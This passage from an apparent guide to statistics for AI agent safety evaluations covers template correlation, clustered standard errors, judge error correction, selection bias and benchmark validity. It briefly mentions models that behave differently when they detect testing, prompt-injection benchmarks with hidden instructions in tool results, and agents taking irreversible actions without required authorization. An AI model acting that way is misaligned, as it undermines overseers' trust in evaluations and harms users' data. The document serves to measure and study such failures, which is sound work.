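The ordinary intervals were about 13.5 points wide in every row, because their formula uses only the number of problems and the spread of their scores. With ten templates, an evaluator would have reported the same precision as with 100, but the interval would have missed the true score about half the time.

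The correlation between problems from the same template was about 0.74, so 100 problems from ten templates gave only about as much information as 13 independent ones. The correlation would have been lower with one answer per problem, because averaging 16 answers removes most of the random variation within a template. An agent suite with one run per task should therefore have a weaker correlation than a similar suite with many runs per task.

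The second benchmark was SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 software issues from 12 code repositories. Using the published results of 129 agents and other systems, Qiu found a median correlation of only 0.034 between issues from the same repository. Issues in one repository share a codebase but usually involve different bugs, whereas variants of a mathematics template need the same reasoning. The correlation fell to 0.012 once Qiu allowed for difficulty, so much of it came from some repositories having harder issues.

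Drawing the tasks from fewer repositories still reduced precision. The standard deviation was 7.1 points for 40 issues drawn at random and 9.0 points for 20 issues from each of two repositories, so the two-repository set gave about as much information as 26 random issues. When all 40 issues came from one repository, the coverage of ordinary confidence intervals fell from 95% to 83%.

These two correlations, 0.74 and 0.03, are too far apart to justify a default value. Neither benchmark measures unsafe actions, and tasks generated from a template built around one tempting shortcut may be correlated more like tasks from a mathematics template than like tasks from the same repository.

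### Predicting the loss before an evaluation

An evaluator who knows $r$ can choose the number of templates before running anything. To test whether a pilot can be used to estimate $r$, Qiu estimated it from templates based on 15 of the original questions, then used that estimate to predict the spread of scores on templates based on the other 85.

The design effect alone predicted that ten templates would give 2.77 times the standard deviation of 100 templates. The measured ratio was 3.52. The simple formula assumes an unlimited supply of templates, but 100 was a large share of those available, and drawing most of a pool leaves less room for luck. With $M$ templates in the pool and $N$ variants of each, the corrected variance for a single level of difficulty is

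$$\left(1-\frac{G}{M}\right)\frac{\sigma_b^2}{G} + \left(1-\frac{V}{N}\right)\frac{\sigma_v^2}{GV} + \frac{\sigma_a^2}{GV}$$

Here $\sigma_v^2$ is the variance between variants of a template, and $\sigma_a^2$ is the variance from chance in the answers. Together they make up the earlier $\sigma_w^2$. If the suite uses every template in the pool, the first term disappears. The formula predicted a ratio of 3.49 when applied to each level of difficulty.

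Those figures are medians over 20 random splits into pilot and test questions. Single pilots were less accurate, with errors from −13% to +16% across the designs. For ten templates, estimates from six-question pilots ranged from 38% too low to 20% too high. On SWE-bench Verified, results from ten earlier systems predicted the spread for a typical new one within 3% when the tasks came from two or more repositories, and predictions from three systems were nearly as accurate. Correlations for individual systems varied, mostly between 0.007 and 0.073, so a team should estimate its own system's correlation once it has results.

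The pilot on GSM-Symbolic took 2,560 model calls, more than the 1,600 in the evaluation it was used to plan. A pilot is worthwhile when a team reuses the estimate for many versions of its agent, or when earlier results already exist.

Qiu's first attempt also had a flaw that a team with generated tasks could easily repeat. Pilot and test templates were separated within each level of difficulty, but templates at different levels often came from the same original question, so most of the pilot questions reappeared in the test. If the invented team writes an easy and a hard template from the same disk task, it should label both with that task and keep them in the same group.

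The mix of tasks can also create a correlation. Qiu grouped the competition problems in MATH-500, which has no templates, by subject and difficulty. Drawing whole groups at random produced a strong correlation of 0.40, and the design effect predicted the resulting spread fairly well. When every draw had the same mix of subjects and difficulty, the extra spread disappeared. A team whose generator always produces the same share of easy and hard tasks should therefore measure $r$ within each level of difficulty.

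### Clustered standard errors

After an evaluation, the results themselves show how much the templates differ. Miller recommends *clustered standard errors*, which add up the deviations from the average within each group before squaring them. With $s_{i,c}$ as the score on task $i$ of template $c$ and $\bar s$ as the overall average, the basic form is

$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{clustered}} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_c\Big(\sum_i (s_{i,c}-\bar s)\Big)^2}$$

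If the tasks in a group are unrelated, their deviations tend to cancel, and the resulting standard error is close to the ordinary one. If the tasks always have the same outcome, their deviations add up, and each group counts as one observation.

Suppose the agent without the confirmation rule is unsafe on 60 of the 200 generated tasks. Three templates have ten unsafe runs each, four have five, five have two and eight have none. The average is three per template, so the deviations within each template sum to 7, 2, −1 or −3. The squares of these sums add up to $3\times49+4\times4+5\times1+8\times9 = 240$ across all the templates, and the clustered standard error is $\sqrt{240}/200$, or 7.7 points. The ordinary formula gives 3.2 points, so the 200 tasks provide about as much information as 35 independent ones.

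Miller found differences of this kind on three established tests, using Anthropic's models:

| Test | Questions | Groups | Clustered ÷ ordinary standard error | Effective sample size, roughly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP (reading) | 9,622 | 588 passages | 3.05 | 1,000 |
| RACE-H (reading) | 3,498 | 1,045 passages | 1.10 | 2,900 |
| MGSM (mathematics in several languages) | 2,500 | 250 questions | 1.88 | 700 |

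DROP has almost three times as many questions as RACE-H but gives a less precise estimate. In MGSM, each question appears in ten languages, and the ratio of clustered to naive standard errors implies a correlation of about 0.28 between scores on translations of the same question.

All three tests have hundreds of groups. The clustered standard error becomes unreliable when there are only a few. If a suite has a single template, all its tasks form one group and their deviations from the average sum to zero, so the standard error is exactly zero. With two groups of equal size, the standard error depends only on the difference between the two group averages.

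The *cluster bootstrap*, which resamples whole groups instead of single tasks, has the same weakness. Qiu measured how often its 95% intervals contained the true score:

| Groups in the suite | Tasks per group | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 50 templates | 2 | 97% |
| 20 templates | 5 | 93% |
| 10 templates | 10 | 85% |
| 8 repositories | 5 | 91% |
| 4 repositories | 10 | 82% |
| 2 repositories | 20 | 53% |
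| 1 repository | 40 | 0% |

For the invented team's 20 templates, a clustered interval is usable but probably a little too narrow. A common correction for $G$ templates multiplies the variance by $G/(G-1)$ and replaces 1.96 with the value from a t-distribution with $G-1$ degrees of freedom, here 2.09. The interval for the 30% rate then widens from 15%–45% to 13%–47%. Corrections of this type can't make the interval reliable for a suite with one or two templates, because the results contain almost no information about how templates differ.

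### What to use with few templates

One solution is to take the correlation, $r$, from the pilot. Qiu did this and multiplied the width of the ordinary interval by $\sqrt{1+(V-1)r}$. For ordinary pass rates on the concentrated designs, coverage rose to between 93% and 98% on GSM-Symbolic and to 94% or 95% on SWE-bench Verified, even when all 40 issues came from one repository.

The method failed for pass@16, the chance of at least one correct answer in 16 attempts. Coverage was only 85% with 20 templates and 76% with ten. The pilot's estimates of $r$ for this measure ranged from 0 to 0.61, so they were of little use, and Qiu couldn't rule out that the widening factor was also wrong for pass@16. The chance of at least one unsafe run in several attempts, which a safety team might report, is the same type of measure, so the widened interval may not work for it either.

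The other solution is a *hierarchical Bayesian model*, which describes the templates and the tasks within them together. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested one on simulated data. The overall rate is $\theta$, each group $t$ has its own rate $\theta_t$ scattered around it, and $d$ controls how tightly the groups cluster:

$$\theta \sim \mathrm{Beta}(1,1) \qquad d \sim \mathrm{Gamma}(1,1) \qquad \theta_t \sim \mathrm{Beta}\big(d\theta,\, d(1-\theta)\big)$$

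In this model the intraclass correlation is $r = 1/(d+1)$. To compute an interval, the program draws many random pairs of $\theta$ and $d$, weights each pair by how well it fits the number of successes in every group, and takes the middle 95% of the weighted values of $\theta$. Of the methods that Bowyer and colleagues compared, only this one had correct coverage at every set size. The ordinary and clustered intervals both had incorrect coverage on small sets.

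As with single rates, the simulation favours the Bayesian method because its prior matches the simulated data. The prior on $d$ puts half its probability on correlations above 0.59 and only about one part in 8,000 on correlations below 0.1. That may suit near-identical variants, but it practically rules out the values Qiu found for software repositories, so the intervals for repositories would be too wide. An evaluator with earlier results should choose a prior for $d$ that fits them.

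The same model helps when no run is unsafe. Kaur warns against putting the effective sample size into the Clopper-Pearson formula, which needs a whole number of independent trials, and recommends a *beta-binomial* model, the one that results from scattering group rates in this way. The probability that all $V$ variants of all $G$ templates are safe is then

$$\left[\prod_{i=0}^{V-1}\frac{d(1-p)+i}{d+i}\right]^{G}$$

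Setting this to 5% and solving for $p$ gives the upper bound. For 200 safe runs on 20 templates of ten variants:

| Correlation within templates | 95% upper bound on the unsafe-action rate |
|---|---|
| 0 (independent tasks) | 1.5% |
| 0.1 | 2.1% |
| 0.74 | 7.9% |
| 1 (variants always agree) | 13.9% |

At $r=0.1$, the shortcut with 105 effective tasks would have given 2.8%. The design effect describes variances, so the shortcut is only a rough guide when every outcome is the same. The bound in the last row is the same as for 20 clean runs on the original tasks, because variants that always agree add no information.

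### This generator's tasks or tasks not yet written

Whether an evaluator should allow for templates depends on the claim. The claim may be about the generator itself, such as "the agent is unsafe on 30% of the tasks that this program produces". If the program picks a template and its details afresh for every task, the tasks are independent draws from that population. Two tasks may share a template by chance, but the outcome of one does not help predict which template the next will use. The ordinary standard error is then correct, however strong the correlation within templates.

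It is even slightly too large if the suite contains every template in fixed proportions, because the choice of templates then adds no variance, leaving only the variance within templates.

A broader claim would be that the confirmation rule makes the agent safer on coding work in general, including kinds of task that nobody has turned into a template yet. For that claim the templates are the sample, and the design effect applies in full. The table gives the standard error for the same 2,000 tasks from 20 templates at a true rate of 30%, in percentage points:

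| Claim and method of drawing tasks | $r = 0.1$ | $r = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|
| This generator, equal numbers from every template | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| This generator, independent draws | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Templates not yet written | 3.4 | 7.3 |

*SOTA or Luck?* (2026), a paper on how chance inflates top leaderboard scores, describes the same choice for resampling SWE-bench tasks. Resampling individual tasks treats them as independent draws. Resampling tasks within each repository keeps the mix of repositories fixed, and resampling whole repositories accounts for what tasks in the same repository have in common. An evaluator can run all three and see whether the conclusion changes.

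Zhou and colleagues calculated NetArena's intervals with the ordinary formula, so the intervals apply only to tasks from this generator. On 5,000 generated capacity-planning tasks, the margin at a 30% rate is ±1.3 points, which is correct if the generator draws the tasks independently. But the tasks cover only 12 types of action. If those types represent all the operations that a network planner might need, and the correlation $r$ is 0.1, the 5,000 tasks give as much information as about 117 independent tasks, and the margin is ±8.3 points. If $r$ were 0.04, the margin would still be ±5.3 points.

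Those correlations are assumptions, but some correlation is likely because Zhou and colleagues found that tasks that add a device were hard for every agent. Their conclusion that one agent clearly beats the others on 5,000 tasks therefore holds for NetArena's planning tasks but is weaker evidence about network planning as a whole. Zhou and colleagues also call for tests on unseen types of task. The developers chose the 12 types by judgement, so even the wider margin applies only to types similar to those 12.

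### Templates and the safety gain

When both agents attempt the same tasks, the information added by generated tasks depends on how correlated the *differences* in the agents' outcomes are across tasks from the same template. If some templates are more dangerous for both agents, subtracting one agent's outcome from the other's cancels that shared effect, so the differences may be nearly independent even though the unsafe-action rates are not. The differences can be correlated, however, when a safety change works on some templates and not on others.

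The confirmation rule is a likely case, because it applies only to commands that delete data or change permissions. Suppose it makes all ten variants safe on four of the 20 templates and changes nothing on the other 16. The gain is 20 points, and the 40 discordant tasks are all improvements. An exact McNemar test on the tasks gives a p-value of $2/2^{40}$, about two in a trillion. But those tasks come from only four independent templates, and the same test on the templates gives a p-value of $2/2^4$, or 0.125. The rule therefore works on these templates, but the evidence that it would help on others is still weak.

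The methods for paired tasks need only a small change. In a sign-flip test, the evaluator flips the signs of the differences for all variants of a template together. Miller also gives a paired clustered standard error, which replaces the score in the formula above with the difference on each task.

*Agents' Last Doubt* (Liu, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) gives a real example of how much the grouping matters. It presents SURE-Act, a small model that decides whether an agent should ask the user, look something up or act. SURE-Act was tested on ToolSandbox, a tool-use benchmark whose tasks belong to families of related variants. The development pool had 82 families, and another 89 were new to the system.

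For each comparison, Liu and colleagues averaged the gain over about 20 *partitions*, which are different selections from the same pool of families. The variation between partitions gives a standard error, and the partition intervals extend 1.96 published standard errors on each side of the average. Resampling whole families gives a separate interval that applies to new families. All figures are in points on a 0-to-100 scale.

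| Comparison | Mean gain | Interval from partitions | Interval from families |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified 8B agent, new families | 2.2 | 0.3 to 4.0 | −2.1 to 6.6 |
| Unmodified 4B agent, new families | 5.8 | 3.9 to 7.6 | −0.6 to 13.0 |
| Unmodified 8B agent, development pool | 3.4 | 1.8 to 5.0 | −1.9 to 8.0 |
| Decision rule from SAGE-Agent | 15.1 | 11.4 to 18.7 | 6.7 to 24.3 |
| Decision rule from Calibrate-Then-Act | 14.4 | 10.4 to 18.3 | 5.8 to 23.7 |

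8B and 4B are the model sizes, in billions of parameters. All five gains look significant when partitions are the unit of analysis. When families are the unit, the three gains over the unmodified agent could be zero, and only the two large leads over rival decision rules remain significant. The partitions reuse the same families, so adding partitions narrows the partition interval without adding any new kind of task. In separate comparisons on stored results, the family intervals were 6 to 7.5 times as wide as the partition intervals.

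Family size can also change the estimate itself, because an average over tasks gives large families more weight. When Liu and colleagues counted every family equally, three alternative versions of their system went from a gain to a loss, while the main version's gain on the development pool fell only from 3.4 to 3.0 points. A generator that makes 100 variants of one template and five of another creates the same problem, so the simplest choice is to generate the same number of variants from each template.

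These gains in task performance did not extend to safety. In all three comparisons with the unmodified agent, SURE-Act slightly increased the rate of critical errors, which are irreversible actions taken without the required authorization.

### Dividing a budget between templates and variants

The rule for dividing a budget between tasks and repeated runs also works for templates and variants. If a new template costs $c_t$ to write and check, and each variant costs $c_v$ to generate, check and run, the best number of variants per template is

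$$V = \sqrt{\frac{1-r}{r}\cdot\frac{c_t}{c_v}}$$

For a safety gain, $r$ is the correlation of the paired differences, and $c_v$ includes a run of both agents. Suppose a template costs the team \$1,000, more than a single task because an engineer must also write the rules for varying it, and a variant costs \$20. The best number of variants is 21 at $r=0.1$ and seven at $r=0.5$. With \$30,000, the team could choose among these designs:

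| Variants per template | Templates | Tasks | Effective sample size, $r=0.1$ | Effective sample size, $r=0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29 | 29 | 29 | 29 |
| 10 | 25 | 250 | 132 | 45 |
| 20 | 21 | 420 | 145 | 40 |
| 100 | 10 | 1,000 | 92 | 20 |

The largest suite is never the best, and at $r=0.5$ its 1,000 tasks give less information than 29 separate ones. A team that doesn't know $r$ can start with about ten variants per template, which comes within roughly 10% of the best result in both columns. It can then estimate $r$ from the first results and use that estimate to decide how to spend the rest of the budget. If $V$ is already well above $(1-r)/r$, the money is better spent on new templates. Qiu measured a correlation of 0.74 on GSM-Symbolic. At that correlation, going from five to ten variants per template lowers the standard error by only about 2%.

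The team needs the equivalent of about 60 independent tasks for the confirmation rule. If the paired differences for variants of the same template have a correlation of 0.1, four variants of each of the team's 20 existing templates are enough. If the correlation is 0.5, those 20 templates can't provide the equivalent of more than 40 independent tasks, however many variants the program produces. The team would then need about 33 templates with ten variants each.

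## Errors that remain however many tasks there are

With 33 templates and ten variants of each, the invented team could measure its safety gain fairly precisely and still get the wrong number. Random error changes from one evaluation to the next and shrinks as the suite grows. *Bias* pushes every evaluation in the same direction. The average squared distance between the measured rate and the true one is

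$$\text{variance} + \text{bias}^2$$

Adding independent tasks reduces only the variance. Suppose the true unsafe-action rate is 1%, but scoring errors raise the measured rate to 2.9% on average. On 20,000 independent tasks, the 95% interval would run from about 2.7% to 3.2%. The interval formulas use only the recorded outcomes, so they can't detect scoring errors.

### Mistakes by the judge

A judge's *sensitivity*, $\mathrm{Se}$, is the share of unsafe runs that it flags. Its *specificity*, $\mathrm{Sp}$, is the share of safe runs that it leaves unflagged. If the true unsafe-action rate is $p$, the recorded rate is on average

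$$q = \mathrm{Se}\,p + (1-\mathrm{Sp})(1-p)$$

The first term counts the unsafe runs that the judge catches, and the second counts its false alarms. With a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 98%:

| True rate | Recorded rate | Share of flagged runs that are really unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 29.9% | 95% |
| 10% | 11.3% | 84% |
| 1% | 2.9% | 32% |
| 0.5% | 2.5% | 19% |
| 0% | 2.0% | 0% |

When the true rate is 30%, the missed runs and the false alarms almost cancel, so a team that checks its judge on a dangerous agent may see nothing wrong. When the true rate is 1%, two thirds of the flagged runs are false alarms. A safety change that halves the true rate from 1% to 0.5% lowers the recorded rate only from 2.9% to 2.5%, or by about a sixth. Detecting that smaller fall takes about 19,000 tasks per group, compared with 4,670 with a perfect judge, and both recorded rates would still be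 far too high.

A judge can also look more accurate than it is when its errors cancel out. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) checks whether titles recommended by language models exist in a catalogue. Its judge made 8 false positives and 16 false negatives, which partly cancelled and shifted the overall rate by only 4 percentage points. The same judge would have a different bias on a catalogue for which the models invented a different share of titles.

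### Correcting the rate with human labels

If the evaluator knows the sensitivity and specificity, solving the equation for $p$ removes the bias:

$$\hat p = \frac{\hat q + \mathrm{Sp} - 1}{\mathrm{Se}+\mathrm{Sp}-1}$$

This is the Rogan-Gladen estimator, from 1978. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) both apply it to language-model judges. People label a sample of runs, and the evaluator estimates the judge's sensitivity from the runs labeled unsafe and its specificity from the runs labeled safe.

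Those estimates also have random errors, which matter most when unsafe runs are rare. Suppose people label 200 runs as safe and the judge wrongly flags four of them. The estimated specificity is 98%, and a recorded rate of 2.9% becomes a corrected rate of 1.0%. But the Wilson interval for the false-alarm rate runs from 0.8% to 5.0%, so the corrected rate could be anywhere from below zero to 2.3%. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, one specificity estimate was based on three labels, and three of the four rates corrected with it were negative.

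A poor judge makes the correction even less precise. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes that the variance of the corrected rate grows with $1/J^2$, where $J = \mathrm{Se}+\mathrm{Sp}-1$. A judge with $J=0.5$ therefore roughly doubles the standard error.

It also warns against using one set of labels to correct the results of two different models. Suppose the confirmation rule has no effect and both agents are unsafe in 30% of runs. The judge detects 95% of the unsafe runs without the rule but only 70% with it, because an agent that asks a question before deleting the wrong folder looks careful. The recorded unsafe rates are 29.9% without the rule and 22.4% with it. If the team corrects both rates using the sensitivity it measured without the rule, it gets 30% and 22%, a false safety gain of 8 points. The team should label runs from both agents and estimate the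 judge's errors separately for each.

For rare behaviour, it often takes less work to have people read every flagged run. In 2,000 runs with a true rate of 1%, the judge from the table would flag about 59, of which 19 are unsafe. Reading those 59 removes the false alarms and brings the measured rate to 0.95%. Unsafe runs that the judge missed are harder to find. If people also read 300 unflagged runs and find nothing, up to 1% of the unflagged runs could still be unsafe, which would make the true rate about twice the measured one. Runs scripted to take the unsafe shortcut provide more cases for testing the judge's sensitivity, although a script's behaviour may be easier to recognize than an agent's.

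People should label without seeing the judge's verdict. The labelling form in *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* showed the verdict, which probably made the judge look more accurate than it was.

### What evalstats found

Arawjo's evalstats software uses a related correction, *prediction-powered inference*. Let $f_i$ be the judge's verdict on run $i$ (1 for unsafe, 0 for safe) and $y_j$ a person's verdict on one of $m$ randomly chosen runs out of $N$. The basic estimate is

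$$\hat p = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i + \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}(y_j - f_j)$$

Suppose a judge flags 20% of 500 runs. On 50 of them, chosen at random, it flags 12 and people flag 9. The judge is 6 points too high on that sample, so the estimate drops from 20% to 14%. The confidence interval includes the uncertainty from having only 50 human labels. evalstats also gives the judge's verdicts less weight when they agree poorly with the human labels.

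Arawjo's simulations show that high agreement with people is not enough to justify tests on raw judge scores, although researchers often cite it for that purpose. For yes/no verdicts, a judge with a kappa of 0.81 (kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect) still produced false positives in about 37% of tests instead of 5%. For ratings on a five-point scale, the risk was highest at agreements of 0.80 to 0.90, which researchers usually call almost perfect. These simulated judges had biases that affected the compared groups differently. A judge that makes the same errors on two equally unsafe agents does not create a difference between them.

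The same problem occurred with real data. Six language models rated 860 student essays on four topics, and their average rating had a kappa of 0.66 with human ratings. A test for a difference between topics gave a p-value of 0.0002 on the models' ratings, but 0.47 on the scores of trained human raters, who had scored all the essays. With 30 human labels per topic, the corrected test gave a p-value of 0.31. Over 300 random choices of which essays to label, it was significant 5% of the time.

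In a final check of the whole package, coverage stayed close to 95% with and without the judge correction across 717,600 simulated analyses of 15 to 1,000 items. The bootstrap also did badly on paired yes/no results, where no version that Arawjo tested reached 95% coverage even with 100 items. Arawjo recommends the Bonett-Price interval, which adds one imaginary improved task and one imaginary worsened task before calculating the difference. For the invented team's five improved tasks and one worsened task, it gives a safety gain of −6 to 42 points.

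Arawjo sets a minimum of 15 human labels per agent and advises at least 30. That advice suits pass rates better than rare unsafe actions. If 1% of runs are unsafe, a random sample of 30 has a 74% chance of containing none. The judge's verdicts are also less useful when unsafe runs are rare. Arawjo measures their usefulness by $\rho^2$, the squared correlation between the judge's and people's verdicts, and considers a judge worth using at about 0.4 or above and not worth using below about 0.2. For the judge with 95% sensitivity and 98% specificity, $\rho^2$ is 0.87 when 30% of runs are unsafe but only 0.30 when 1% are.

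The correction in evalstats needs at least 50 judged items. The hypothetical team has only 20 tasks and 40 runs, so it should have people read every run.

### Tasks kept because the agent failed on them

If a team keeps only the tasks on which its agent misbehaved, perhaps because safe runs seem wasted, the recorded unsafe-action rate will be too high. Suppose the team writes 100 tasks, and the agent has a 30% chance of taking an unsafe action on each. The team runs each task once and keeps the 30 or so on which the agent acted unsafely. The recorded rate on these tasks is 100%, but if the team reruns the same agent on them, the rate will be about 30%.

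If the team had added a useless rule before the rerun, it would have seen a safety gain of 70 points. With 30 tasks, about 21 would have changed from unsafe to safe and none from safe to unsafe, giving an exact McNemar p-value of about one in a million. The test can't correct for the selection, and a larger suite would only make the p-value smaller.

The false gain is smaller when tasks differ in danger, because selection then also picks out the tasks that really are dangerous. If $B$ is the variance of the true rates between tasks, the expected rate on the rerun is

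$$p + \frac{B}{p}$$

With the values assumed earlier for repeated runs, $p=0.3$ and $B=0.14$, the rerun would give an unsafe rate of 77%, so a rule with no effect would seem to cut unsafe behaviour by 23 percentage points. Likewise, if a team keeps only tasks that its agent passed in a single earlier run, a harmless change will seem to lower the pass rate.

The remedy is to discard the runs used to select the tasks and run *both* agents again on those tasks. In the extreme case, both would then be unsafe about 30% of the time.

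Fresh runs remove the effect of luck, but the suite still contains only tasks that were difficult for the original agent. In the invented team's results, the rule made five tasks safe and one unsafe. If the team had kept only the six tasks that were unsafe without the rule, it would have missed the one that the rule made worse. To catch such harm, the team needs to include a random sample of tasks that the original agent handled safely, or select tasks by their content instead of by that agent's failures.

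### Test tasks and users' work

A suite can also give an accurate rate for the wrong mix of tasks. Suppose the agent is unsafe on 40% of tasks that involve deleting files and 2% of all others. If half the suite involves deletion, the measured rate is 21%. If only 5% of users' jobs involve deletion, the rate for users is 3.9%. Reweighting corrects this, as it does for difficulty levels, but it can't help with jobs that the suite leaves out. If the suite doesn't cover a tenth of users' jobs, and the rate on the rest is 3.9%, the overall rate could be anywhere from 3.5% to 13.5%.

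The same reasoning applies when no test prompt leads to harm. Kaur points out that this result sets no upper limit on harm in use unless the evaluator assumes something about how harm on the test prompts relates to harm in use. All the harm could come from requests that the test almost never includes.

Kaur compared the harmful requests in AdvBench and HarmBench with 9,089 real queries from a public collection of chatbot conversations. The benchmark prompts' average similarity to one another was 0.18 on a word-based measure and 0.19 on a meaning-based one. Their similarity to the real queries was only about 0.056 on both measures.

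This shows that the benchmarks don't represent ordinary use, which they were never meant to do. Some of the gap would appear between any narrow set of prompts and any broad one. By two other measures of distance, the benchmarks were about as far from each other as from the user queries, so the size of the gap depends on the measure. Kaur also acknowledges that the comparison leaves out deliberate attacks, the part of real traffic that matters most for catastrophic risks. The benchmarks could be close to real attacks, but Kaur knows of no large public collection to compare them with.

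For agents, the environment matters as well as the request. Zhou and colleagues state that success in NetArena's emulated networks does not show that an agent is ready for a real one. Real networks have noisy or missing measurements, a mixture of tools, settings that drift over time and hidden dependencies between systems. NetArena also tests connections after every routing command, so the agent quickly finds out when it has broken something, whereas an engineer on a live network may not find out until a customer complains. Zhou and colleagues still consider emulators useful for finding failures before a real trial, because commands in an emulator have real effects and mistakes carry over to later steps. A failure in the emulator is therefore a better guide to real use than a success.

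A model may also behave differently when it can tell it is being tested. Kaur notes that this would make a clean result weaker evidence than the formulas suggest. Generating more tasks that the model can recognize as tests wouldn't help.

### Whether a safety score measures safety

Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, asked whether one agent-safety benchmark can stand in for another when a developer chooses a model. They ran four benchmarks on up to 22 models released in 2024 and 2025:

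| Benchmark | What the model does | Models with usable scores |
|---|---|---|
| R-Judge | Decides whether recorded agent runs were unsafe | 21 |
| InjecAgent | Reads tool results that contain hidden instructions | 22 |
| AgentHarm | Receives harmful requests that take several steps | 19 |
| AgentDojo | Does office tasks while exposed to hidden instructions | 5 |

The first three benchmarks ranked their 18 shared models very differently. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, had the best safety score on AgentHarm but recognized only 4% of the safe runs as safe on R-Judge, the lowest share of the 18.

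R-Judge's headline score, F1, combines the share of unsafe runs that a model catches with the share of its "unsafe" verdicts that are right. If a share $\pi$ of the recorded runs is unsafe, a model that answers "unsafe" every time scores

$$F_1 = \frac{2\pi}{1+\pi}$$

In R-Judge, 52.7% of the runs are unsafe, so labeling every run unsafe gives an F1 score of 0.690, which is higher than the scores of five of the 21 models. Adding more runs with the same proportion of unsafe runs would not change that score. The average of the accuracy on safe runs and the accuracy on unsafe runs is a better measure, because labeling every run unsafe scores only 0.5 on it.

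Wang and colleagues also gave the models two tests of knowledge and reasoning, MMLU and GPQA, to separate safety from ability. R-Judge's F1 had a rank correlation of 0.76 with MMLU, so its headline ranking may largely reflect ability. The share of safe runs that a model recognized had a correlation of only 0.16. How closely R-Judge results track ability therefore depends on which metric a developer uses.

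After adjusting for scores on two ability tests, MMLU and GPQA, Wang and colleagues found no significant correlation between any of the three widely run safety benchmarks and success on ordinary customer-service tasks. This is weak evidence that the benchmarks measure something separate from practical ability, because with 18 models the study could reliably detect only correlations of about 0.62 or more. It had about a 35% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.4. The adjustment also leaves out skill with tools, which neither ability test measures.

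The strongest adjusted correlation, 0.72, was between AgentHarm and a separate test of whether models comply with harmful requests disguised by known tricks. Resampling whole developers gave an interval from 0.17 to 0.97. The correlation supports reading AgentHarm as a measure of compliance with harmful requests, but not of safety in general.

The number of models can also be too small. In an early result from the same study, R-Judge and AgentHarm seemed to conflict, with a correlation of −0.64 across seven models. With 18 models, the correlation was 0.02. A quarter of random seven-model subsets gave correlations of at least 0.5 in either direction, and extra tasks per model wouldn't have prevented that.

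### Agents that fail before they can do harm

AgentHarm measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes, so a failed attempt counts as safe. Llama-3.1-8B's high safety score could therefore come from refusals, incompetence or both. But a weak model doesn't always score well. Mistral-Nemo scored slightly lower than Llama-3.1-8B on GPQA and did far worse on AgentHarm.

On InjecAgent, Llama-3.1-8B gave valid output on only 116 of 300 items and resisted the attack on 37 of those. Its safety score is 32% if invalid outputs are excluded, 12% if they all count as successful attacks, and 74% if they all count as safe. Less able models tended to produce more invalid outputs, so this choice affects their scores most. Evaluators should decide how to count invalid outputs before seeing any results, and report how many there were.

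Hazards in ordinary tasks create the same difficulty. An agent can delete the wrong folder only if it gets far enough to find the folder. Compare two hypothetical agents on tasks that they can't complete without meeting the hazard:

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that reach the hazard | 90% | 30% |
| Unsafe share of those runs | 20% | 40% |
| Unsafe-action rate | 18% | 12% |
| Highest possible pass rate | 90% | 30% |

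Agent B has the lower unsafe-action rate but is twice as likely to cause harm once it reaches the hazard. If a new version of B becomes capable enough to reach the hazard as often as A but is no more careful, its unsafe-action rate could rise to 36%. Reporting the pass rate beside the unsafe-action rate lets readers see this risk. The share of unsafe runs among those that reach the hazard is also useful, but it isn't a fair comparison by itself because a weak agent may reach hazards only on the easiest tasks.

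Some agents avoid harm by doing too little. Zhou and colleagues found that some of their agents often failed to act in the Kubernetes tasks even when a safe repair was available, while agents built on GPT-4o tended to make unsafe repairs.

The pass rate and the unsafe-action rate together don't determine how often the agent completed a task safely. Without the confirmation rule, the invented agent passed 14 tasks and was unsafe on 6, so it may have completed anywhere from 8 to 14 tasks safely. With the rule, it passed 13 and was unsafe on 2, so the range is 11 to 13. The number of safely completed tasks could therefore have risen by as many as five or fallen by as many as three. The team can find the actual change by counting the existing runs that passed without an unsafe action.
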